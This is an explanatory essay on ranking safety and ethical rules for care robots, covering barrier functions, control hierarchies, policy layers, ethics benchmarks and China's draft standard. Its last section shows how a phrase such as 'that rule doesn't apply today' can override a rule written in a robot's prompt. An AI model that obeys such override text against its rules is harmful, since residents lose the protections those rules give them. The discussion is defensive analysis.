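Robots move through continuous space, where a table of squares is a poor fit. A *control barrier function* does similar work with a formula. The designer defines a function *h* of the robot's situation, such as its position and speed, so that *h* ≥ 0 describes the safe set. The filter permits only actions for which

*dh*/*dt* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the robot starts inside the safe set and always meets this condition, it never leaves.

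The mission controller proposes an action, and a safety filter picks the permitted action closest to it. *LIDS Seminar* (2025), MIT LIDS's announcement of a talk by Aaron Ames of Caltech, describes such filters as real-time wrappers around desired commands. Ames helped develop barrier functions for robots.

Suppose the tea robot rolls towards a resident who is standing still. It has to keep at least half a metre away, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. From a speed of *v*, it needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, so a suitable function is

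*h* = *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/2,

where *d* is the distance to the resident. If *u* is the robot's acceleration, then *dh*/*dt* = −*v* − *vu*. At a speed of 1 metre per second, with α = 1, the condition simplifies to *u* ≤ *h* − 1.

| Distance to the resident | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 | 1 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1 | 0, so it may not speed up |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 | −0.5 m/s², so it has to brake gently |
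| 1 m | 0 | −1 m/s², so it has to brake fully |

A more urgent delivery changes the command that goes into the filter but not the right-hand column, so a barrier function can keep a need above every mission without weights. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter doesn't change it.

In this example a safe action always exists, since full braking stops *h* from falling. This depends on the braking force, on the resident standing still and on accurate distance readings. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot would need a full metre to stop and would reach the resident instead of stopping half a metre away. If the resident walks towards the robot at half a metre per second, full braking from a distance of 1 metre takes one second. The robot and the resident each cover half a metre, and they collide. If the sensor overestimates every distance by 30 centimetres, the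 half-metre gap is really 20 centimetres.

### From sensor data to a safe set

In a real building, nobody can write down *h* by hand. Caltech researchers have published methods for computing it from sensor data, and their work on keeping robots from endangering people reached the general press in October 2026 with Novinky.cz's *Aby neohrožovali lidi. Vědci pohyby robotů hlídají matematikou*. Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, start from a local map that marks which places are occupied. They set *h* to zero at the edge of every obstacle and solve Poisson's equation,

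∇²*h* = *f*,

in the free space between, where *f* is negative. This equation also describes the shape of a stretched sheet under pressure that is pinned down at its edges. In one dimension, with walls 2 metres apart and *f* = −2, the solution is *h* = *x*(2 − *x*). It is 0 at each wall, 0.75 half a metre from either, and 1 in the middle. The distance to the nearest wall would have a sharp peak in the middle, where its slope is undefined, whereas this function is smooth, and the filter needs the slope. Bahati and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid and a four-legged robot.

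The function still has to account for the robot's size. *Layered Safety* (2026) shrinks the free space by the robot's outline, separately for each direction the robot can face. A robot 60 centimetres wide in a 2-metre corridor could then place its centre anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 metres from one wall.

An arm is harder to keep safe because any part of it can hit something. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) describes a filter that checks points all over an arm and recomputes the safety function about 100 times a second. When a second robot arm entered the first one's workspace from various angles, the first kept all 30 of its checked points clear. According to the paper, this works only for obstacles below a certain speed, which depends on how fast the arm can react and accelerate. A person lunging to catch a falling cup could well exceed that speed.

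Such a filter can also surround a learned model that nobody can verify. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training like SafeVLA's leaves a robot's behaviour dependent on probabilistic outputs, and proposes a layer of explicit safety constraints that needs no retraining. *VLPSA* (2026) reports using a filter of this type on a physical robot arm, including around moving obstacles. To keep the arm out of its map of obstacles, the software discards any sensor reading within a set distance of the arm's surface. This loses no information about obstacles as long as none starts inside that distance and the robot keeps its safe distance afterwards. If a resident's hand were already resting on the arm when the system started, the filter would presumably treat the hand as part of the robot.

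Geometry also doesn't show what an obstacle is. According to USC Viterbi's *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe* (2026), a standard robot reaching into a full fridge will freeze to avoid knocking over an empty water bottle. A rule against all contact is easy to write, but it treats the bottle the same as a person's hand. *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields* (Bahati, Bena and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that gives priority to avoiding the riskier obstacles. The filter relies on a separate step to recognise each obstacle and assign its risk level, and the filter's guarantee does not cover mistakes in that step.

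Barrier functions therefore suit needs that a designer can express through distances, speeds, forces or temperatures. A designer could protect privacy in part by treating a closed bedroom as a forbidden region. But a barrier function would not stop the robot from mentioning a resident's diagnosis in the hallway, because the robot's position and speed are not what make the remark wrong.

### When no action is safe

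Two safety limits can each be reasonable and still conflict. Suppose a robot carrying tea may brake at no more than 0.5 m/s², to avoid spilling it, and must stop at least half a metre from a person. A resident steps out of a doorway 1.2 metres ahead while the robot is moving at 1 m/s. To stop in time, the robot has to brake within 0.7 metres, which requires about 0.71 m/s². No action meets both limits, so a filter that treats both as absolute has no solution to return.

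Robots with many moving parts are more likely to face collision limits that leave no permitted movement, because every link of an arm adds its own limits. In *Rethinking Robot Safety*, Chen (2026) treats imperfect safety functions as inevitable and proposes an algorithm for such cases. It achieved robust collision avoidance in simulation and on a real humanoid working in clutter. This is useful, but when the limits can't all be met, the algorithm has to relax at least one of them, so the original guarantee no longer fully applies.

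Designers often prepare a fallback for such moments. An older approach, the Simplex architecture, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, more thoroughly verified one that can override it. For a wheeled robot, the simpler controller might only need to apply the brakes, but a two-legged robot that switches off its motors falls over, possibly onto someone. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. This seems a sensible default in a warehouse, but if the robot were holding a hot cup over a resident's lap, dropping to its knees could cause the injury it was meant to prevent.

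In the doorway example, most people would rather the robot spilled some tea than ran into the resident. The designer can build in that judgement by ranking the limit on collisions above the limit on spills.

### Ranking a robot's movements

*Prioritised whole-body control* ranks the tasks that a single robot's joints must carry out together. A humanoid may have to keep its balance, hold a cup level, reach towards a table and keep its head turned towards the resident, all at once. The controller solves these tasks in order of priority, many times a second, and each task can use only the freedom of movement left by the tasks above it.

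If a robot's base moves at speed *u*₁ and its arm extends at speed *u*₂ along the same line, the cup in its hand moves at *u*₁ + *u*₂. The top task is to hold the cup still while the resident takes it, which requires *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 0. Any pair of speeds (*z*, −*z*) satisfies this, so *z* is free for lower-ranked tasks. The second task is for the base to back away at 0.2 metres per second. This fixes *z* at −0.2, and the arm extends at 0.2 metres per second to compensate. A third task, to keep the arm from extending, has no effect because *z* is already fixed.

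With a weighted sum, the third task would still affect the robot's motion. If the robot minimised the sum of the squared task errors, with a weight of 10 on the cup task and 1 on each of the others, the base would back away at about 0.105 metres per second and the arm would extend at 0.095. The cup would drift about a centimetre every second while the resident was trying to take it.

For several joints, engineers write a task as *J*₁*q̇* = *ẋ*₁, where *q̇* lists the joint speeds, *ẋ*₁ is the desired motion and the matrix *J*₁ relates the two. All the best solutions have the form

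*q̇* = *J*₁⁺*ẋ*₁ + (*I* − *J*₁⁺*J*₁)*z*,

where *J*₁⁺ is a generalised inverse of *J*₁ and *I* is the identity matrix. The first part performs the task as well as possible. The bracket removes from *z* anything that would disturb it, so the next task can choose *z* freely.

Safety limits are usually inequalities, such as "keep the elbow at least 30 centimetres from the resident", and this formula does not cover them. Escande, Mansard and Wieber (2014), in *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, developed a solver that accepts inequalities at any level. At level *k* it finds the smallest violation *w*ₖ for which

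*A*ₖ*q̇* ≤ *b*ₖ + *w*ₖ

has a solution, while it holds the violations at higher levels at the minimum already found. It was fast enough to control a humanoid in real time, and on rankings made up only of equalities it ran about ten times faster than earlier solvers.

The solver returns an answer even when the limits conflict. If the collision limit ranks above the spilling limit, the robot in the doorway example brakes at 0.71 m/s² and exceeds the spilling limit by as little as possible. A designer can combine the two methods by putting a barrier condition at the top level.

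A strict ranking works much better here than it did for the risk of a scald, where options rarely tie exactly. A humanoid has dozens of joints and needs only some of them to hold a cup level, so many movements tie exactly on the top task, and the robot can use the lower-ranked tasks to choose among them.

The method guarantees that, at each instant, no lower task makes a higher one worse, provided that the model of the robot's body is accurate. But the controller does not plan ahead, so a lower task can stretch the arm into a posture from which it cannot pull back in time when a resident moves. Planners that optimise over the next few seconds reduce this problem but require more computation. The method is also limited to what joints can do, so it can rank balance above reaching but cannot represent a resident's right to refuse therapy.

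### Checking permission before acting

Some needs concern whether the robot may do something at all. For these, designers can place a policy check between the software that chooses tasks and the parts that carry them out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate layer that every requested action must pass through. The layer checks whether the robot may use the required ability and whether the action complies with written policies. It then monitors the action during execution and can interrupt it, start a recovery procedure or hand control to a person.

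The policies can vary with the setting. An action that is allowed in simulation might require a person's approval in a room full of people, and a care home could change its rules without retraining the robot. Designers can also write policies for some of the ethical constraints that barrier functions miss. For example, "Do not enter a bedroom unless the resident has agreed" makes permission depend on a condition that software can check before the robot opens the door. Inspectors could read the rules, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network.

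Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 randomised trials in simulation. Their layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Other methods that filter actions beforehand did equally well, but the layer did better when conditions changed after an action had begun. In those cases, the robot always continued unsafely without the layer. With the layer, it did so 22.2% of the time, and recovery succeeded 90.7% of the time. The monitor detected 61.3% of violations that arose during an action, while the methods that checked only beforehand detected none.

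Continuing unsafely in more than a fifth of cases is still a high failure rate for a top-ranked need, and the trials involved no physical robot. Qin and colleagues proved that every action passes through the layer, but the layer can still misjudge an action. They also found a trade-off between detecting problems and letting tasks continue, so a stricter monitor would presumably interrupt more deliveries that were going well.

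A policy check can only use facts it receives in a testable form, such as a record that Mrs Jones agreed to a visit at three o'clock, though she may have changed her mind since. Honesty is harder to test. If the robot tells a confused woman that her daughter is waiting in the dining room, its honesty depends on where the daughter is and how the woman will understand the words. Some proposed ethical layers simulate an action's outcome before permitting it, but someone must still specify which outcomes count as deception and how serious that is compared with a missed lunch.

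## Turning ethical values into ranked rules

No sensor measures values such as privacy, honesty or a resident's right to refuse medicine. Before a robot can rank them, someone has to choose measurable stand-ins and decide which value matters more when two conflict. These decisions are ethical judgements that the people who live with the robot may disagree with, though papers often present them as engineering details.

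### A score for autonomy

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident puts off the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the resident still hasn't taken the medicine. It can report this to a care worker, record it and wait for the next dose, or remind the resident again. Reporting protects the resident's health but may override a deliberate choice by the resident.

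To compare these actions, the robot gives each one a score for autonomy:

| Action | Autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Obey the resident's instruction | 1 |
| Only record the missed dose | 0.5 |
| Remind the resident again, for the *n*th time | −0.1 × *n* |
| Report to a care worker, or disobey an instruction | −0.7 |
| Physically restrain the resident | −1 |

Some of the scale's ratings are debatable. It rates the seventh follow-up reminder as bad as a report, and physical restraint as less than one and a half times as bad as a report. Most residents would probably object to the rating for restraint. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately simplified the set-up and do not intend it for real use, but a working robot would need some scale of this kind.

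They also gave the robot two fixed rules: obey the resident, and report any dose that the resident acknowledges but does not take. The robot can make an exception to a rule if a library of past judgements supports doing so and the result suits its "character", which consists of settings for autonomy, wellbeing and willingness to take risks. A practitioner with over ten years in elder care supplied the judgements.

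Suppose the library advises against a report because of the resident's autonomy. The robot rules out the report if the report's autonomy score is below (*C* − 10)/10, where *C* is the autonomy setting. The robot cannot report when *C* is 8 (a limit of −0.2), but it still can when *C* is 2 (a limit of −0.8).

Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters. When a missed dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four reported it at the first opportunity. They differed over a painkiller when the resident had missed no earlier doses. Two reminded the resident again and eventually only recorded the missed dose, while the one most concerned with wellbeing told the care worker. The fourth, which valued autonomy but avoided risk, neither recorded nor reported the missed dose and kept reminding the resident, which few people would call respect for autonomy.

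This flexibility is reasonable for painkillers but would be dangerous for a top-ranked need, because a rule the library can override is not really top-ranked.

### Simulating the outcome of each action

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory took a different approach, based on predicting what will happen to people. Their robot has an ordinary controller that proposes actions and a *consequence engine* that simulates each one, using a model of the robot and its surroundings. A further layer compares the predicted outcomes and decides which actions to allow. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, the simulation can also reveal harm that the robot would allow by doing nothing, for example by failing to intercept someone walking into danger. A safety filter that checks only the robot's own movements would miss this harm.

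Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, set out the logic for a robot near a person and a hole in the floor. Each predicted outcome has one score for the person and one for the robot, with 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and more for a fall. The layer then works as follows:

1. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it allows the actions that are safe for the robot.
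2. Otherwise, it allows only the actions with the least dangerous outcome for the person.

This is a strict ranking in the spirit of Asimov's laws, since the robot's own safety matters only when the options are equally safe for the person. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but it may bump into them deliberately to stop someone from falling.

Winfield, Blum and Liu tested a consequence engine in 2014 with e-pucks, wheeled robots a few centimetres across. One e-puck ran the engine, and others stood in for people. When one "person" headed for a hole, the robot diverted it every time. With two in danger, the robot sometimes saved one and occasionally both, but in 14 of 33 runs it took so long to choose between them that both fell in.

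The ranking puts people's safety above the robot's goal, but it doesn't rank one person above another when both are in equal danger. The robot also made each decision with no memory of the last one, so a small change in anyone's position could make it turn round. A person would probably pick someone and keep going. A designer can copy this by making the robot stick to its choice unless the alternative becomes better by a clear margin.

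The e-puck trials didn't test ranked rules. According to Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, the robot scored each action with a weighted sum of its distance from the goal, the danger to itself, the danger to the "people" and how close it would come to them. Its success with one person therefore shows only that simulating consequences can work. For their formal verification, the researchers replaced the sum with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who would suffer it. This verification can show that the robot picks the least harmful of the outcomes it predicts, but not that its predictions are right.

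Vanderelst and Winfield later built a version for Nao humanoids that simulated only a sample of the possible actions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) describes the test, in which the robot had to intervene because one of two possible destinations was dangerous. When the engine predicts a violation, it interrupts the controller's plan and sets new goals. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) points out that the engine may replace these goals before the robot achieves them if the surroundings change, so indecision could presumably return.

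Tolmeijer and colleagues also cover a related system that adds up the possible unethical outcomes and minimises the number of people harmed. This method can decide between harming one person and harming three, but it can't resolve the choice that the e-puck failed to make. All of these robots judged outcomes by physical danger, so their simulations would not flag a lie as unethical.

### A moral theory as a constraint

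Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep ethics out of the robot's task score altogether. The designer describes the task in the usual way, with situations, actions and rewards, and adds a moral principle ρ that classifies every policy as acceptable or not. The robot then looks for the policy π that

maximises *V*(π) subject to ρ(π) being true,

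where *V* is the value of the task. They wrote principles based on three moral theories and applied them to a simulated self-driving car:

- Divine command theory: the policy must have no chance of leading to a forbidden situation.
- Prima facie duties: neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance.
- Virtue ethics: the robot may act only in ways that match the recorded behaviour of a moral exemplar.

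They also defined the *price of morality*, the task value that the robot loses by complying with an ethical principle. Suppose the quickest way to bring tea to the garden room is through Mrs Jones's bedroom. That route takes 40 seconds and scores 28 points, while the corridor takes 100 seconds and scores 25. A principle that forbids entering bedrooms without permission then has a price of 3 points, or one minute's delay. A manager can easily decide whether protecting Mrs Jones's privacy justifies that delay.

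The number of points the robot gives up depends heavily on the choice of theory. If a scald is a forbidden situation, the robot has to wait, as it does under a strict ranking, and gives up all 27 points that route A would have earned. If avoiding scalds is a duty with a tolerance of 0.1% per trip, the robot can take route B and gives up only 6 points.

The price measures only the loss in task performance. A principle that forbids nothing has a price of zero, so a low price is not evidence that a principle is good. Like other fixed limits, a principle also gives the robot no guidance when no policy is acceptable.

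### Leaving some rules unranked

Every method so far needs an answer when two values conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, allow designers of automated vehicles to leave some conflicts open. Each rule in a *rulebook* measures how badly a course of action violates it, with 0 for full compliance. The designer ranks some pairs of rules and leaves others unranked, which makes the ranking a *partial order*. Plan *x* is at least as good as plan *y* if,

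for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, some higher-ranked rule is violated less by *x*.

This gives the same results as a strict lexicographic order when the ranking is complete, but a partial ranking can leave some pairs of plans *incomparable*, meaning that neither plan is at least as good as the other.

In the medication robot example, suppose a rule against force ranks above everything else and nobody has ranked autonomy against health. The violation scores below are invented.

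| Option | Force | Autonomy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain the resident and give the medicine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Report to a care worker | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Report to a care worker and the resident's family | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Record the missed dose | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The rulebook excludes restraint because avoiding force ranks highest. It also excludes telling the family, which harms autonomy more than telling only the care worker and does nothing extra for health. That leaves reporting to the care worker and recording the dose. Reporting is better for health and recording is better for autonomy, so the rulebook does not rank either above the other.

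Incomparable options are not equally good. If reporting and recording were equally good, any small improvement to the report would make it the better option. Suppose the robot reports more discreetly, which lowers the autonomy violation from 0.7 to 0.6. The discreet report is better than the ordinary one but still incomparable with recording the dose.

This can cause trouble for a robot that keeps reconsidering. It could start with the discreet report, switch to recording, and then switch to the ordinary report. The rulebook allows each switch, but the robot ends up with a worse plan than it started with. Like the dithering e-puck, it needs to remember its earlier choices.

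A partial order reflects designers' judgments more accurately than a full one when they have no good reason for part of the ranking. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate by Censi and colleagues that a rulebook for one region would need nearly 200 rules. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, and a full ranking orders every pair. Designers can easily rank some, such as pedestrians' safety above passengers' comfort, but they would have to guess at others, and a robot would follow those guesses as rigidly as well-founded priorities.

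Partial orders also make it easier to divide authority. Adding a priority to a rulebook can settle an open comparison, but it never reverses one that is already settled. A national regulator could put the rule against force at the top, and a care home could then rank autonomy above health without making restraint acceptable again.

However, the robot still has to do something about the missed dose. If the software takes the first option on its list or the one that uses less battery, the designer has still ranked the options, but without disclosing it. It would be better to choose the tie-breaker openly. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot follows the resident's instructions when its ethical layer recommends several actions, which makes autonomy the tie-breaker. The robot could ask a care worker when a decision can wait a few minutes, but not when two people are heading for a hole.

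### Testing agents on ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether learning agents can follow a full ranking of moral norms. Its 98 scenarios are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes, often at the cost of another life. The agent moves around a small grid and can pull levers or push people, animals and robots. It loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for reaching its goal and loses 100 if it is harmed. The task reward gives no points for saving anyone else.

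Each norm has four parts: a label, a function that measures how far a policy shows a behaviour, a "force" that sets the norm's priority, and a mark for whether the behaviour is required or prohibited. The norm's score *M* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is full compliance. A *morality chain* lists the norms in order of force, and no two may have the same force.

To get a single grade, Rosen and colleagues take a weighted average of these scores. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher one has the weight

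(sum of all lower weights + 1) ÷ β,

where β is the smallest difference in scores that should matter. With β = 0.01, a chain of two norms has weights of 200 and 1. Adding a third norm at the top gives it a weight of 20,200, and a fourth would need 2,040,200.

In one scenario, the agent can do nothing and let five people die, pull a lever so that three die, or push one person in front of the trolley, which kills that person and saves the others. The two norms are to avoid harming anyone personally and to minimise deaths. Rosen and colleagues' formula gives these grades:

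| Choice | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm ranks first | Minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the two norms changes the best choice from pulling the lever to pushing someone to their death. The grades in the table also give little information about lower-ranked norms. When avoiding personal harm comes first, letting two extra people die lowers the grade by only 0.002.

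The main experiments used four chains. One minimises harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots. Another puts avoiding direct, personal harm ahead of minimising total harm. The remaining two add a norm against harm to the agent itself. Rosen and colleagues compared five kinds of agent:

- one that acted at random
- one trained only on the task reward
- one with an adjustable penalty, like the multiplier in SafeVLA
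- one trained with constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each update in order to respect a cost limit
- one with a fixed penalty for violating norms, which they call expert reward shaping.

Some of the average grades were:

| Scenario and top priority | Random | Task reward only | Adjustable penalty | Constrained optimisation | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lever, fewest humans harmed | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
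| Harder lever problem, fewest humans harmed | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Push or lever, no personal harm | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Push, lever or self-sacrifice, no personal harm | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

The agent with the adjustable penalty did worse than the random agent in 13 of the 14 reported combinations of chain and scenario, and the agent trained only on the task did worse in 12. Training for the task evidently made these agents less likely to follow the norms. The metric can also give a high score to an agent that has learned nothing. The random agent scored 0.955 in the self-sacrifice scenario, presumably because an agent that moves at random seldom manages to push anyone.

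The fixed penalty won all 14 comparisons, but this is limited evidence that large weights work better than true rankings. The penalty used weights from the same formula as the grade, so the agent trained on nearly the same measure used to grade it. The scenarios are also small and have known limits on every score, which favors large weights. Even so, with weights of 200 and 1, an agent could push someone in 0.4% of episodes and still score higher overall by saving more people in the others.

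Rosen and colleagues found that common safe-learning methods can fail even when the agent knows exactly who is on which track. A care-home robot would first have to work out who is in danger. They did not test an algorithm that learns ranked objectives separately, such as those of Skalse and colleagues, so their results do not show whether strict ranking would have done better.

They also acknowledge that a strict order cannot represent tragic dilemmas, in which two norms have equal force. Agents that followed the top norms well often neglected the lower ones. In the chains with a norm against harm to the agent, both constrained optimisation and the fixed penalty protected humans almost perfectly but let the agent be harmed, which is probably the right priority for a robot.

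### Who sets the ranking

A benchmark can show whether an agent follows a chain, but somebody has to choose the chain. In research, the researcher usually chooses it, often without saying so. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed attempts to teach agents ethical behaviour by reward and found that most did not state their ethical assumptions. In two of the papers, researchers trained an agent to play a vegan version of *Pac-Man*, in which eating ghosts is wrong. Unstated assumptions are harmless in a game, but a care home can't dispute a robot's values if nobody has written them down. Most experiments also compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, so they provide little evidence about which way of encoding values works best.

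Experts are an alternative, but they also disagree. Ramanayake and Nallur asked two ethicists to rate their robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, taking into account each robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion. The ethicists gave the same rating in only 12 of 24 cases. They disagreed most when the resident had already missed two doses of a moderately important medicine. Both robots that put autonomy first had called the care worker at once, as the practitioner advised. One ethicist gave them 5, and the other gave them 3, reasoning that robots with that character should have respected the resident's choice. The ratings were mostly favourable, but they measured how well each robot's behaviour matched its assigned character as well as whether it did the right thing.

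Letting everyone vote may not produce a ranking either. Suppose that a home has equal numbers of residents, relatives and staff, who rank three values as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Privacy | Health | Independence |
| Relatives | Health | Independence | Privacy |
| Staff | Independence | Privacy | Health |

Two groups out of three put privacy above health, two put health above independence, and two put independence above privacy. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. The home could use a different voting rule, but different reasonable rules might produce different rankings. It could also leave the three values unranked and have the robot ask the person affected.

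Differences between places raise the same problem on a larger scale. Ramanayake and Nallur cite the Moral Machine experiment, a large international survey which found that people's expectations about whom a self-driving car should spare vary with culture. They argue that it can be wrong to impose a majority's values on a group with a different culture, so robots should be tuned to each site. Tuning their method takes only a few settings and some new cases in the library, but they expect a rulebook to be expensive to adapt, partly because Censi and colleagues recommend a nationwide public consultation.

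Local tuning is sensible for how often a robot reminds people or whether it knocks twice. It is riskier for top-ranked needs because whoever controls the settings may not represent the residents. An understaffed home might lower the autonomy setting so that more residents take their medicine on schedule. A resident's right to refuse therapy, which every group in Zhong and Schmiedel's study supported, should not depend on a manager's settings.

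Values also change, so Ramanayake and Nallur recommend updating the library regularly. Someone with the proper authority must therefore be able to revise a top-ranked need, but an impatient user must not be able to override it. A slow, public procedure for changes would meet both requirements.

### China's plan for a mandatory standard

China intends to make some of these requirements legally binding. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. The ministry's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites objections between 3 and 9 December. The consultation covers the plan to write the standards, whose wording is not yet final.

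Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describe the ethics standard as a uniform minimum for the robot's whole life, from development to recycling. Robots would have to:

- make clear that they are robots for as long as they are switched on
- obtain informed consent for the use of personal data and protect privacy automatically in intimate settings
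- encrypt biometric data, delete stored data on time and destroy it irreversibly when the robot is scrapped
- get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact
- limit excessive emotional companionship, never encourage emotional dependence, and let users switch off the emotional mode with one touch
- carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter.

Many of these are easy to turn into constraints. An inspector can check whether a robot has the switch and whether it waits for confirmation before a hug. A policy check could enforce the confirmation on any mission. "Excessive" companionship is much harder to turn into a constraint. A limit of two hours of conversation a day would be measurable, but it would treat a lonely resident who enjoys talking to the robot the same as one who has stopped seeing friends because of it.

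The published requirements set minimum standards but do not rank the values beyond them. Automatic privacy protection in a bathroom could stop the robot from noticing a fall. Frequent reminders that it is a machine could distress a resident with dementia. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists data recording and sensitive personal data among the subjects of the other standards, and a robot that keeps detailed records for accident investigators will hold more private information. If the final texts make all of these requirements mandatory without ranking them, manufacturers will have to decide what happens when they conflict.

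Stan reports that three Chinese robot makers, UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what their robots can do, which should keep the requirements practical, but they also have an interest in making the requirements cheap to meet. The standard targets robots for home care, elderly care, childcare and public services, and many of the people those robots look after would struggle to comment on a technical document within a week.

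The standard is part of a larger programme. In August, Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported a draft plan that included ethical requirements and social impact assessments. Two days before MIIT's proposal, the science ministry issued separate guidelines for research and development. According to People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), they call for human primacy and a way to suspend, adjust or stop a robot by hand. These guidelines come closer to a ranking, because a person's decision to stop the robot would override whatever it was doing. They also call for developers to prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation in robots for children, older people and people with disabilities.

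Unlike an ethicist or a care home, a state can make every manufacturer comply. National rules therefore suit protections that should not depend on who bought the robot, such as consent to intimate contact. They work badly for detailed rankings on which residents reasonably disagree, because a mistake would affect every robot in the country and could take years to correct.

### Control of the ethical layer

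Whoever sets the ranking also has to keep others from changing it. Vanderelst and Winfield raised this concern about their own kind of robot in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016). They imagined a robot called Walter that helps a person win a guessing game by pointing out the right cup and stopping them from choosing the wrong one. They then built a version with two humanoid robots, one playing the person, and used large buttons on the floor instead of cups.

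To help, the robot has to predict how each action would affect both the person and itself. The same predictions would be useful for exploiting the person. Vanderelst and Winfield warn that an ethical layer is therefore easy to misuse, because someone can change the values it serves without changing the rest of the system. A robot without such a layer can still hurt people, but it is less able to predict which actions would do so.

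Designers should still include ethics despite this, because a robot has to foresee harm to people in order to prevent it. But the ranking needs at least as much protection as the brakes. The identifier in the Chinese plan would help investigators trace a robot after an incident, but it would not stop anyone from altering the robot's values beforehand. A manufacturer could make the robot reject any change that lacks a valid digital signature, and keep a record of who approved each change. The resident's family could then find out whether the robot that ignored a refusal was following the home's published ranking or one that somebody had secretly substituted.

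## Rankings written in words for robots run by language models

Many newer robots have no formula in which a designer could place a ranking. A language model that can also interpret camera images reads the user's request, breaks it into steps and passes each step to a controller. Rachman and colleagues credit general-purpose models with an "astonishing ability" to run robots. The designer of such a robot usually writes the ranking out in words. For a care home it might read:

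1. Do not injure anyone.
2. Do not enter a bedroom without the resident's permission.
3. Carry out users' requests, unless this would break rule 1 or 2.

A manager could write this ranking in five minutes, and it covers privacy, which a barrier function mostly cannot. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues used language models to turn words into drive functions, which then ran as ordinary code. Here no such code exists, so the robot follows the ranking only if a model interprets the text correctly and acts on it every time.

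### How the text gets in

The simplest method is to put the rules in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives together with the camera images and the request. The designer can change them without retraining the model. But the model processes the rules, the images and the resident's request for tea in the same computation, and no separate component checks whether rule 3 conflicts with rule 1.

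Designers can also train the model on the rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then learns from the revisions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, combines training with a prompt. They train models to reason step by step about a particular robot body's limits, which the designer supplies as text. The model writes out its reasoning, so an engineer can read why it declined to lift a heavy box.

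Alternatively, a separate *judge model* can check each proposed action against the rules. If the software blocks every action the judge rejects, the judge works as a gate, much like the policy check that Qin and colleagues placed in front of a robot's actions. The designer can also keep the resident's messages out of the judge's prompt so that pleading has no direct effect on the verdict, but those messages may include the permission that rule 2 requires.

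### Why the top rule can still lose

A language model gives each possible output a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If *z* is the score for entering a bedroom minus the score for waiting outside, and these are the only two options, the probability of entering is

1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

A rule in the prompt lowers *z*, and other text can raise it again. With invented numbers, it might go like this:

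| The prompt contains | *z* | Chance that the robot enters |
|---|---|---|
| The request for tea | 0 | 50% |
| The request and the rule | −7 | 0.09% |
| The same, and "it's extremely urgent" | −3 | 4.7% |
| The same, and "that rule doesn't apply today" | 1 | 73% |

Real models generate output one fragment at a time, and the effects of different sentences don't simply add up. But the rule still behaves like a large weight in a weighted sum, so enough opposing text can outweigh it. In the method by Rietz and colleagues, a forbidden action scores minus infinity, which no reward can offset. Writing "this rule has absolute priority" in a prompt only lowers *z* a bit further, so opposing text can still outweigh the rule.

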